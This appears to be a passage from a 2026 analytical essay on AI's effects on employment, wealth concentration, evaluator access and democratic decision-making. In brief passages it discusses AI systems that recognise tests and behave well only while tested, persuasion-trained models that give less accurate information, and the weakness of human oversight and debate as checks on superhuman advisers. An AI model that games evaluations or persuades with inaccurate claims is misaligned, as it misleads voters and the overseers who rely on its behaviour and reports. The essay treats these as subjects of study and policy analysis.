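Other data support the basic pattern. Using government records of employers and their workers, Tucker (2026), of the US Census Bureau, reports in *You're (not) Hired* that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent over ten quarters in the industries and states most exposed to AI, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Tucker estimates that interest-rate changes may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France fell more in exposed occupations, although firms that used AI intensively had not cut their total staff more than other firms.

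Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no sign that AI had raised unemployment among recent graduates. They reasoned that AI's effect might first become visible in June, July and August 2026, when a new class of graduates entered the job market. Unemployment among recent graduates was not unusually high for a summer, and it had not risen significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The results were similar when they included people who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one.

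The two findings can both be correct. A graduate who becomes a shop manager instead of a programmer lowers employment in an AI-exposed occupation but is not unemployed. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* traces most of the decline to fewer people moving straight into exposed jobs from outside the workforce, and finds only a slight effect on overall unemployment. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* disputes that AI exposure caused the weak job market for young graduates.

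So far, the loss falls mostly on people who were never hired. They have no job to strike or resign from, so their absence does not weaken the leverage of those already employed. The loss could matter more in twenty years, when today's junior staff would have become senior experts. If firms have trained too few of them, the remaining experts will be scarce and powerful, unless AI can do the senior jobs too.

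### Pay and the labour share

Findings on pay conflict more sharply. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms have changed how many young people they employ, but not their base pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper by the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Claude to do. They found that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations declined by 6.7 percent after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. Service workers had by far the largest decline, 24.3 percent, and top earners had none.

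That last result calls for caution, because low-paid American service workers had unusually large raises just after the pandemic, and their wage growth would probably have slowed after 2023 even without AI. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* describes an earlier Danish study, in which Humlum and Vestergaard matched a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to government records and found no effect on earnings or hours. But the study covered people who already had jobs during the first years of chatbots, so it would have missed applicants who were not hired.

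None of these effects is large enough to explain the record-low US labour share. Edlich and Slok put the total loss of pay at $28 billion a year, roughly 0.1% of an economy of about $30 trillion. If AI eventually drives the labour share towards zero, as Restrepo's model implies, the process has hardly begun.

### Forecasts and what they rest on

The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. It gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading laboratory. If that estimate is right, better AI helps to build the next model sooner, and past trends will underestimate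 future progress.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had not seen AI significantly speed up AI development, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A month later, the laboratory's chief called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, so even the people closest to the evidence describe it inconsistently.

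Business leaders also disagree about jobs. Fairlie and Wu note that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in 2025 that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear, whereas OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that AI has displaced fewer workers so far than he expected. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, calls talk of job losses nonsense and thinks AI increases the demand for labour. All three have a commercial interest in AI, and the hiring data do not yet fit either Amodei's warning or Huang's view.

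Predicting when AI will do a job requires more than a forecast of when it will be able to. Restrepo describes two ways automation could proceed once the necessary software exists. If computing is plentiful, firms automate each kind of work as soon as they can, and some workers suddenly lose income. If computing is scarce, firms use it where it saves the most, and the change is gradual.

His own figures suggest that computing could be scarce for some time. He puts a human brain at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and all the world's computers at about 10²¹. Eight billion brains would have between eight thousand and eight million times the capacity of all existing computers. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would take 13 to 23 years to match them. This estimate is rough and could be much too long, because a machine can answer a telephone without imitating a whole brain,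 and better software reduces the computing each task needs. But it shows why someone could accept the AI Futures Project's dates for the technology and still expect most people's work to matter in 2035.

Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, asks whether automation leads households to consume more or less. In his model, automation lowers consumption when it hits low-skilled workers hard, makes retraining difficult and benefits few owners. It raises consumption when productivity gains are large and ownership is broad. Using rough indicators, he places the United States near the boundary between these outcomes. He chose the unfavourable case as a stress test, not as a prediction that living standards will fall.

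### Desk work and physical work

Almost all the evidence of AI's effects comes from work people do with information. The Dallas Fed lists cashiers, cleaners and people who move freight among the least exposed workers, and secretaries and customer service staff among the most exposed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young people fell in occupations built on codified knowledge, which can be learned from a textbook. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that, in 2026, unemployment was higher in occupations where people can work remotely. That fits Myerson's expectation that AI will threaten people who work through a screen before it threatens those who have to be there in person.

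Restrepo's long-run results cover physical work only because he assumes that computers will be able to control any machines it requires. Korinek and Suh's "bout of automation" scenario may be a better guide to the next few years. In it, AI quickly takes over desk work but a long tail of harder tasks remains, and people who lose office jobs compete for that work. Wages for it would fall, but the country would still need it done. The slowdown in entry into work since 2022 has not affected the electricians and lorry drivers whom the country would miss first.

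## Would a small technical class hold both the knowledge and the wealth?

If AI does most of a country's desk work, whoever owns the systems will decide what they do. Critics of the AI companies compare these owners to a priesthood. They claim that a few people will control AI systems that everyone else has to rely on and cannot check, and that the same people will own what the systems earn.

If the same few people held both the knowledge and the wealth, each would help to protect the other. A parliament that wanted to tax them would need to know how their systems work and where the profits go, and it might have to ask them or their AI. Relying on technology that most people don't understand doesn't create this problem by itself, and neither does concentrated wealth. Drivers rely on engines they don't understand, but rival manufacturers, mechanics and government inspectors can take an engine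 apart. A landowner may own a whole village without knowing anything the villagers don't.

### From priests to "sophocrats"

The French philosopher Condorcet, writing in the 1790s, supposed that even the earliest societies had divided into people "destined to teach" and people who followed them, whether the teachers had real knowledge or were deceiving everyone. According to a summary by The Great Debate, he regarded the priests of his own day as a remnant of this division. In his *Sketch of the Progress of the Human Mind*, the remedy is the right to "submit every opinion to reason" instead of taking another person's word. This works only if people can check what they hear. A computer can check an AI-written proof, so nobody has to trust the company whose model wrote it, but no such check exists for medical advice or a budget forecast.

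By the early twentieth century, officials held much of the knowledge that governing required. Weber (1922), in *Economy and Society*, describes how secure posts, orderly promotion and provision for old age help make officials a distinct status group. In the text reprinted as *Bureaucracy* (2019), he observes that modern office work usually demands thorough training, and that this was becoming as true of private companies as of the state. Weber's officials could frustrate a minister who understood less than they did, but they lived on salaries and did not own the ministry or keep the taxes it collected.

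Machine learning, in which computers find patterns in data, now does some of the work of those officials. Farrell and Fourcade point out in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023) that it classifies people, as bureaucracy does, though in very different ways. In 2021 the sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade called the people with technical control of these systems the "coding elite". They argued that this group had gained power partly by using work that others do for little or no pay.

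*How is digitization changing work?* objects that analysts move too quickly from the spread of software to the conclusion that coders rule us. Its example of sensors in lorries supports the objection, since the sensors measure each driver's performance but it is the driver's boss who uses the figures.

The economist Maximilian Kasy also focuses on the people who set AI's goals rather than those who write its code. In *The Means of Prediction* (2025), he defines AI as automated decision-making that maximises a measurable reward, and points out that somebody has to choose the reward. On a social network, it may be the number of clicks on advertisements. If outrage produces more clicks, an algorithm that promotes outrage is working as its owners intended. The people who choose the reward are those who control data, computing, technical expertise and energy, which Kasy calls the means of prediction.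 Jacobin's *Humanity Needs Democratic Control of AI* (2025) compares this with Karl Marx's view that class power rests on control of the means of production.

Autor (2026), reviewing Kasy's book, asks why AI should be different from breakfast cereal, whose makers also use data, energy and expertise and lose customers who dislike the product. He finds an answer in the book's comparison of AI with enclosure, in which landowners turned common land into private property. Enclosure raised farm output but impoverished many small farmers. Translators and illustrators can still find their work online, but they may have to compete with models trained on it.

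Kasy argues that one citizen who withholds their data achieves almost nothing, because a model learns patterns across many people and can predict that citizen's behaviour from other people's data. A single worker who goes on strike, by contrast, at least leaves a machine idle. Citizens would get comparable leverage from their data only if they made decisions about it collectively.

The philosopher Marina Calloni makes the broadest version of the priesthood claim in *Democracy's Discontent*, a collection by Archibugi, Calloni and colleagues (2026), where she coins the word "sophocracy", from the Greek for wisdom. Unlike technocrats, who solve existing problems, her sophocrats build the systems that determine what people notice as a problem. They also claim to deserve power because they know more, whereas oligarchs hold it because they are rich. She argues that economic power, political power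 and control over knowledge are becoming concentrated in the same people.

Her main example is Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir and an open critic of democracy. One man's opinions are weak evidence about a class, and she does not measure how far the three kinds of power have merged. She also cites Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense over military uses of AI as a sign that companies can put ethics first. But the company decided which uses were acceptable, so the dispute is better evidence for her worry about private control.

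### How a headquarters could learn what its branches know

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people, such as a shopkeeper who knows which customer always wants peppermint ice cream. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI undermines this reasoning because it can record knowledge that used to stay in people's heads and lets a headquarters process far more information than any human manager could. They build on Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018), who argued in *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* that centralising information makes it easier to centralise decisions.

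In one model, the members of a firm divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each member according to what they add to every group that could form. If the firm has only two members, each receives what they could earn alone plus half of what the two gain by working together.

Suppose a company owns a café, and the café's manager knows the neighbourhood. Together they make 100, and neither can make anything alone. If they split the gain from working together equally, each gets 50. Then software learns the neighbourhood's tastes from the till records, and the company could make 90 with a newly hired replacement. Keeping the old manager now adds only 10, so the company gets 95 and she gets 5. Her share falls because the company can do almost as well without her, even though she is as good at her job as before.

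Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also ask who should own the cafés if the aim is to produce as much as possible. As long as managers' knowledge cannot leave their heads, the managers should, because ownership gives them a stronger reason to learn about their customers. Once the knowledge can move, central ownership is certain to produce more if

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

where *N* is the number of branches and *K* is the number whose information headquarters can process. *λ* is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the branches, and *α* is the fraction of that effort's uncoordinated value that she could obtain on her own.

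Suppose a chain has 100 cafés, coordination doubles the value of effort (*λ* = 2), and *α* is 0.2. If headquarters can follow only 50 cafés, the right-hand side is about 2.4 and the condition fails, so either arrangement might be better. If AI lets headquarters follow 80, the right-hand side falls to about 1.5, so the condition holds and central ownership is better.

Much of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence predates modern AI. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has risen from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent. They cite research that links concentration to spending on information technology, but investors buying up and merging small firms also contributed.

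In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb replies that knowledge could flow the other way, from the centre to the branches. He points out that a café chain's head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while much of what the branches do is already in the franchise manual. A manager whose AI could forecast demand and organise supplies might leave and open her own café. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this could happen, but expect the centre to keep its advantage where branches gain a lot from coordination.

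Even if they are right, a country with ten thousand head offices would still have ten thousand separate groups making decisions. Power would pass to a small technical class only if those head offices all depended on a few AI companies that they could not replace.

### How long the leading companies stay ahead

A small technical class might be hard to replace, partly because of the cost of training AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the computing used to train the most advanced models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Few organisations can afford to keep up with that rate, which amounts to at least a millionfold increase in a decade.

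Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of his company's training runs have usually been too high. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. That would make money a smaller barrier than it appears and unpublished methods a larger one, although Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

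Neither barrier has kept others far behind the leading companies. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give users an alternative to those companies. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

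The true gap is larger than Raschka's three months, which measures only how far the public is from the best product on sale. Companies also use models they have not released. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits an internal Claude model, which nobody outside the company could use, with the core of a method for solving a famous logic problem faster than most experts had thought possible.

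A bank that loses access to a closed model can probably manage with one that is three months older. So most customers still depend only weakly on any one company. But the value of a lead depends on how fast models improve. If AI greatly speeds up its own development, as the AI Futures Project expects, a three-month lead could equal several years of progress at today's pace. Open-weight models also exist only because companies choose to publish them, and those companies could stop.

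### What outsiders may see

A company's customers can test the models it sells, but they cannot inspect its training methods or its unreleased models. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, including METR. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but that OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

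These arrangements weaken the claim that nobody outside can check the systems. Six people with staff access can discover things that a thousand customers could not. But the companies chose the evaluators and agreed to the terms. A bank examiner's right to enter a bank, by contrast, comes from the law, so the bank cannot withdraw it. Voters also still have to trust Anthropic, and now METR as well.

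Cryptography is a clearer case of knowledge that stays with a few people. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that experts had examined for two years. Claude and one researcher found the attack in 60 hours, using about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Anthropic had learned something the specialists did not know, but they could check the attack and act on it because Anthropic published it.

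By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had found other weaknesses and told the US government about them. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (recounted by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said they had restricted access to the findings, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not announce a pause.

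There are good reasons to keep a method of breaking codes secret until the codes can be repaired. But people who bank online must now accept the companies' assurance about a danger they cannot examine. This is the closest thing in 2026 to Condorcet's division between those who know and those who follow.

This lead may not last. If open-weight models are six or seven months behind in cybersecurity, somebody else could find the same weaknesses in 2027. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), favours careful disclosure but argues against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

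### Who controls Anthropic

The priesthood claim also requires that the people in control own the earnings. Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, filed in October 2026, separates control from ownership of the earnings. Fortune describes the plan in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. On almost all other matters, a single share carries 50.1 percent of the vote, and the seven founders hold that share through their own company.

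Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, but this would not reduce that vote. Outside investors could therefore own most of the company and have almost no say in its decisions. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though an amendment could change it.

This fits the priesthood claim well on control but badly on wealth. The trustees have authority without stock, and the founders could keep their authority after giving away most of their fortunes. Supporters can argue that this structure protects a company from investors who care only about profit. But citizens cannot vote for the trustees or the founders, and buying the company's shares would give them little influence.

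### Are the engineers part of this class?

For now, an AI company needs people who understand its models, and they can take their knowledge elsewhere. Dario Amodei, for example, was a researcher at OpenAI before he led Anthropic, a competitor.

That power may be temporary. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, though at Google DeepMind 88 percent of changes still need a human. If that share fell to 10 percent, an engineer who resigned in protest would harm the company much less. Like the café manager, she would have taught the system what made her valuable. Kasy doubts that engineers have much freedom even now, because they and their managers must serve the company's profits whatever their personal qualities.

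The "technical class" might then consist of owners and directors who could not build an AI system themselves, but would not need to, provided that the systems obeyed them. Governments could also take control of the systems. According to the published reports, the NSA could only ask for a pause, but states can pass laws, cancel contracts and seize property. If a state controlled the most capable systems, citizens' influence over them would depend on whether the state still answered to voters.

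If this objection is right, it changes who would hold power more than how few people would. If AI replaces the engineers, a company's leaders no longer face one of the groups that, as Hadshar noted, could stop them by refusing to cooperate.

### Cheap advice for everyone else

The economist Lionel Page expects AI to shift power from experts to laypeople. Experts have what he calls intellectual market power when their audience cannot easily judge their claims or compare them with others. His example in *Power to the laypeople!* (Page, 2026) is Didier Raoult, a French scientist who became famous in 2020 for promoting hydroxychloroquine as a covid-19 treatment. One of Raoult's early studies did not assign treatment at random and left out several treated patients who did badly. Another had no control group. Few laypeople could have found these flaws themselves, but now they can ask a chatbot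 and get a clear answer in seconds.

*Will AI stop us getting ripped off?* (Page, 2026) extends the argument to shoppers, and *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) extends it to citizens. AI could check a politician's statements against the evidence and the politician's earlier statements, and search public records for misconduct. In 2016 Brazilian activists launched a project whose software, Rosie, identifies and publishes suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. Page also cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants, in which people who used AI to investigate political questions became better at telling true information from false.

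The gains in that experiment were about the same as those from ordinary internet searches, so it supports the claim that AI can inform citizens, but not that it does so better than existing tools. Earlier hopes for easy access to information also give reason for caution. In 2005 the internet entrepreneur Marc Andreessen said that a 14-year-old in Romania had all the information and software needed to apply knowledge. According to Autor (2024), the opposite happened. Information is only an input to decisions, and making it easier to get gave more power to the highly educated people who make them. AI might break that pattern by supplying judgement as well as information, although judgement was the models' greatest weakness in Epoch AI's tests.

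More fundamentally, the layperson still has to trust the adviser. A patient who doubts one doctor can ask another, who has a different employer and may have trained at a different university. If millions of patients ask the same few models, they depend less on individual doctors and more on the companies that shape the models' answers. Page acknowledges that models have political leanings. He thinks his hopeful scenario requires AI that serves each user's interests, and enough competition and transparency to limit the companies' influence over the advice it gives.

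In *Would I Press the AI Button?*, the law professor and psychologist Fondacaro (2026) notes that most people already live among others who understand more than they do. Relying on AI may not feel like a great loss to them. But they have been relying on many experts who could contradict one another, and it matters whether a few companies replace those experts.

### Would competition spread the gains?

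If several companies sell models that are almost equally good, none can charge much more than the cost of running them, and most of the benefit goes to customers. Goldfarb thinks competing models, especially open ones, would limit the developers' power. He also notes that people have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet. By late 2024, 40 percent of American adults aged 18 to 64 had used it.

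Cheap AI would not necessarily make ordinary people rich. A firm that replaces its staff with AI keeps the savings unless competition forces it to lower prices. Much of the remaining profit could go to whoever owns the chips, power stations and land that AI needs. Wealth could therefore become very concentrated without going mainly to the people who build or direct AI. Restrepo's model does not predict how many people will own the computing power, or whether they will understand the machines.

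Of the claim's three parts, control therefore has the strongest support. Anthropic's founders can outvote everyone else on most matters, and the leading companies decide which models to release, which findings to restrict and, for now, what evaluators may see. Competition does little to change this control, because a rival's cheaper product doesn't give anyone access to what a company keeps to itself. Governments can change it with laws on inspection and company voting, or with the antitrust rules and public alternatives to corporate AI described in *Is AI Good for Democracy?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026). The companies' advantage in knowledge mostly lasts only months, unless they keep a discovery secret and nobody else repeats it. The evidence is weakest that the same small group will own the wealth, since shareholders, suppliers and customers may take large parts of it.

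## Can voters and representatives govern when AI knows more than they do?

Voters have always known less about governing than the people they elect, and much less than the experts governments consult. Elections can still work because voters know how their own lives are going. A woman who cannot explain inflation knows that her rent has risen by a third and that the local clinic has closed. She can vote against the government and leave the next one to work out the causes. An AI system might infer both facts from data, but her vote also gives the government a reason to care about them.

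In elections, voters also have to judge what will work and whom to believe. AI may soon do this better than almost any single voter, though not necessarily better than a large number of voters voting together.

### How a majority can know more than its members

In 1785 Condorcet gave a mathematical reason to trust majorities, now known as the jury theorem. It concerns an odd number of people, *n*, who vote on a question that has a right answer. Each is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, so one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The probability that the majority is right is

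*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), added up over every *k* greater than *n*/2

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. If each voter is right 55 percent of the time, a majority of three voters is right 57 percent of the time, a majority of 101 voters 84 percent, and a majority of 1,001 voters 99.9 percent. The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter is right only 45 percent of the time, a majority of 1,001 is right less than once in a thousand votes.

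The benefit depends on voters' errors being independent. Suppose some of the 1,001 voters copy the answer of one AI model, which is right 80 percent of the time, while the others still judge for themselves.

| Voters who copy the model | How often the average voter is right | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 56% | 99% |
| 100 | 57% | 87% |
| 200 | 60% | 80% |
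| All 1,001 | 80% | 80% |

Copying the model makes each voter more accurate but makes the majority's decision less accurate. If 200 of 1,001 voters copy it, the other 801 can almost never outvote its mistakes, because they would need 501 right answers and can expect about 441. The majority is then about as likely to be wrong as the model, even though only a fifth of voters copied it.

Real voters have never been independent of one another, since they read the same newspapers and take cues from the same parties, so the 99.9 percent figure overstates how reliable democracy is today. Using more models would help. If voters divided evenly among five models whose errors were independent, the majority would be right about 94 percent of the time. But companies train their models in similar ways on much of the same text, so the models probably share many errors. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and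 Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues expect reliance on similarly tuned models to narrow the range of ideas people express in public.

### Can a chatbot change political views?

How much this matters depends on how far people let AI change their minds. The largest test so far is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025). In three experiments, 19 language models tried to persuade nearly 77,000 people on 707 political issues. The researchers then checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

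Extra training in persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to the listener mattered less, so building a persuasive model may not require the resources of a leading laboratory. The training and instructions worked by getting models to pack their replies with information, but they also made that information less accurate. Persuasive but inaccurate information harms voters' collective judgement because it makes many of them wrong in the same direction.

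By June 2026, AI could persuade people in text conversations better than skilled humans could (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). But participants in such experiments have agreed to discuss politics, which most chatbot users seldom do. A chatbot that brings up politics unprompted, as Elon Musk's Grok once did, may annoy its users or reveal that it is trying to influence them. On the other hand, most experiments measure the effect of one conversation, while a real chatbot could try to persuade someone over months.

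*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment that addressed both points and found little effect. This is better evidence about everyday use than a survey experiment, and it should lower fears that a company could secretly change its customers' political views. It is weaker evidence about people who ask a chatbot how to vote, because they have invited the influence.

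### Advice that voters ask for

Voters in several countries already use voting advice applications, websites that compare a person's answers to policy questions with the candidates' answers and recommend the closest match. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research on data from one of these, the Swiss site Smartvote, in which seemingly small design choices substantially changed the recommendations.

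Suppose a voter and two candidates each answer two questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Candidate A agrees with the voter exactly on the first question and is 60 points away on the second. Candidate B is 40 points away on both. If the site adds up the gaps, A is closer, at 60 points to B's 80. If it measures the straight-line distance, B is closer, at about 57 points to A's 60. Neither method is wrong, and few users would ask which one the site uses.

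Unlike a voting advice website, a chatbot has no fixed method that somebody can publish and criticise, and its advice may change with the wording of the question. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a paper on the benefits and problems of using chatbots this way, cites research showing that language models struggle to learn facts that appear rarely in their training text. This is likely to hurt small parties and local candidates most.

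### AI as a mediator

AI might do more for democracy by helping citizens reason with one another. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds that legitimate laws come from free discussion among equals.

In one experimental system, each member of a group writes an opinion on a question. One language model drafts statements on which the group might agree, and a second predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft. The members criticise the most promising statement, and the system revises it. Experiments in April and May 2023 involved 5,734 people in the UK (Sharoff, *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, 2026). Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators a little over 56 percent of the time, modestly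 above the 50 percent that would indicate no preference (*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, 2026).

More encouragingly, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that groups were less divided after the process and that the statements gave minority opinions weight roughly in proportion to their numbers. The system used a language model that is now several generations old, so newer models could probably write better statements. Speed may matter more than quality, since a single system can read thousands of opinions, which a human mediator cannot do.

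The philosopher Volpe objects that the machine searches for the statement most people will accept, whereas Habermas did not think discussion should aim at consensus. People who argue well may end up understanding why they disagree, which would be a failure if the aim were agreement. Sharoff describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI, particularly if they were already sceptical of it. If the sceptics stay away, the group will agree more easily but represent the public less well.

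The newest systems hand more of the work to AI. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI mediators save the mediator's time but not that of the participants, who still have to read, write and come back. It therefore gives each person an AI representative that deliberates for them. Millions of people could then take part, but they would not hear the arguments themselves, and hearing them is presumably why the earlier groups became less divided.

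### The case for rule by those who know

An AI system that judged better than voters would raise the question of why voters should decide at all. Plato raised a similar question by arguing that philosophers would rule better than the public. In the *Republic*, he compares democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm though none of them has studied navigation, and he proposes giving power to a few people who have been educated for decades.

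The philosopher Jason Brennan defends a milder version in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that citizens have a right to competent government, much as a defendant has a right to a competent jury, and that uninformed voters violate it. His alternative is epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. One form gives extra votes to people who pass a test of basic political knowledge. In another, everyone votes and answers factual questions, and statisticians estimate how the same population would have voted had it known the facts. Brennan thinks voters' errors tend to lean in the same direction and so don't cancel out in a large electorate.

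Dahl's reply, in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985), addresses a hard case for democracy, because few citizens understand nuclear strategy and a mistake could kill millions. He argues that governing requires moral judgement as well as technical knowledge, and that people can have one without the other. A strategist may know how many people each plan would put at risk but be no better than a bus driver at deciding whose lives to risk. Guardians would also need somebody to check them, because people who cannot lose power may use it for their own benefit. Dahl accepts that experts can give advice and make many decisions, as long as citizens keep the final say.

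### Would a superhuman adviser change the argument?

Suppose a government can afford one flood wall, and an AI system correctly predicts that the wall could save either 900 homes in a poor town or a factory district worth three times as much. The prediction settles where the water will go, but people can still disagree about whether to protect the homes or the factories. Better knowledge of facts therefore does not refute Dahl's first point.

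A more ambitious system might predict how every citizen would answer after a month of study and reflection. This would be Brennan's statistical scheme with far better data. It would challenge Dahl more strongly, because the values would come from the citizens themselves. But the citizens would still disagree, and somebody would have to decide how to combine their answers. A citizen who thought the system had got her opinion wrong would also need something very like a vote to overrule it.

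On Dahl's second point, an AI system has some advantages over Plato's philosophers. It has no relatives to enrich, and engineers can copy it and test it on thousands of invented cases. But the tests reveal less as the system becomes more capable than the testers, and a system that could recognise a test might behave well only during the test. A government that buys a leading model also gets the rules its developer built into it, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out. A ministry that used the model to decide benefit appeals might apply a company's idea of fairness that parliament had never debated.

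Some people doubt that citizens' participation matters as much as Dahl thought. An essay in Forethought's newsletter argues that, on several plausible moral views, a decision-making process is good if it produces good decisions, whether or not people have a say in them. The essay suggests that humans might keep nearby resources and remain involved in the decisions they care about most. Even someone who accepts this view needs a reason to believe the decisions will be good, so the problem of checking them remains.

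### Dismissing an adviser one cannot evaluate

Representatives already face a version of this problem. A member of parliament votes on bills she hasn't had time to read, on the advice of colleagues and officials who know more than she does. She manages by checking how their past advice turned out, asking someone who disagrees with them, and no longer listening to those who mislead her.

Each of these is harder with an AI adviser. Suppose a minister receives 1,000 recommendations a year from one system, of which 10 are seriously bad. If her staff check 20 at random, they have an 18 percent chance of including a bad one. They would have to check about 260 to raise this to 95 percent. They would also have to recognise a bad recommendation, which is hard when the effects of a policy such as pension reform may take thirty years to appear.

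She could ask a second system to criticise the first. Jurors do something similar when they choose between two lawyers who both know more law than they do. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The hope is that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. The persuasion experiments are a reason for caution, because they found that replies full of information can persuade people even as the replies become less accurate. But the participants heard only one side, and an opponent could have pointed out the errors. Debate would help less if both systems had the same blind spot.

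To stop using an AI system for advice, a minister needs a replacement. She can change suppliers if another company's system is nearly as good, but she can do without AI advice only if her ministry still employs people who can do the work.

In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal think representatives would gradually stop trying to keep control. They assume that an AI system better than most people at every mental task would also be better at governing. People would first let it carry out rules, because it did this so well. They would then be tempted to let it choose which problems to work on, and finally to let it set society's priorities.

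They do not think keeping a human in charge of an off switch would help. They conclude from decades of research on automation that people who only supervise a machine fail to step in when it matters. They call such arrangements "a doomed project", which is too strong. Commercial flying became much safer as autopilots took over more of it, with pilots still in the cockpit. But pilots train regularly for emergencies and can usually tell when an aircraft is losing height. A member of parliament has no comparable training and no instrument that shows when a policy is failing.

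Lazar and Pascal also separate good results from legitimacy, meaning the right to rule. In their view, citizens should decide whether to build such systems, but a few companies are making that choice for them. Companies have asked the public for advice, but they still decide which questions to ask and what to do with the answers. To give citizens control, they would add a publicly funded AI programme and rebuild democratic institutions so that people can and do exercise authority over the systems.

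### The dispute over "handover"

In the autumn of 2026, people at AI companies took up this argument from philosophers. Dean Ball, who leads work on long-term questions at OpenAI, said in an October lecture at Harvard that much of the industry expected AI to take over directing governments and companies. He called this a "silent consensus" and said people held it because they thought the outcome inevitable, not because they thought it good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

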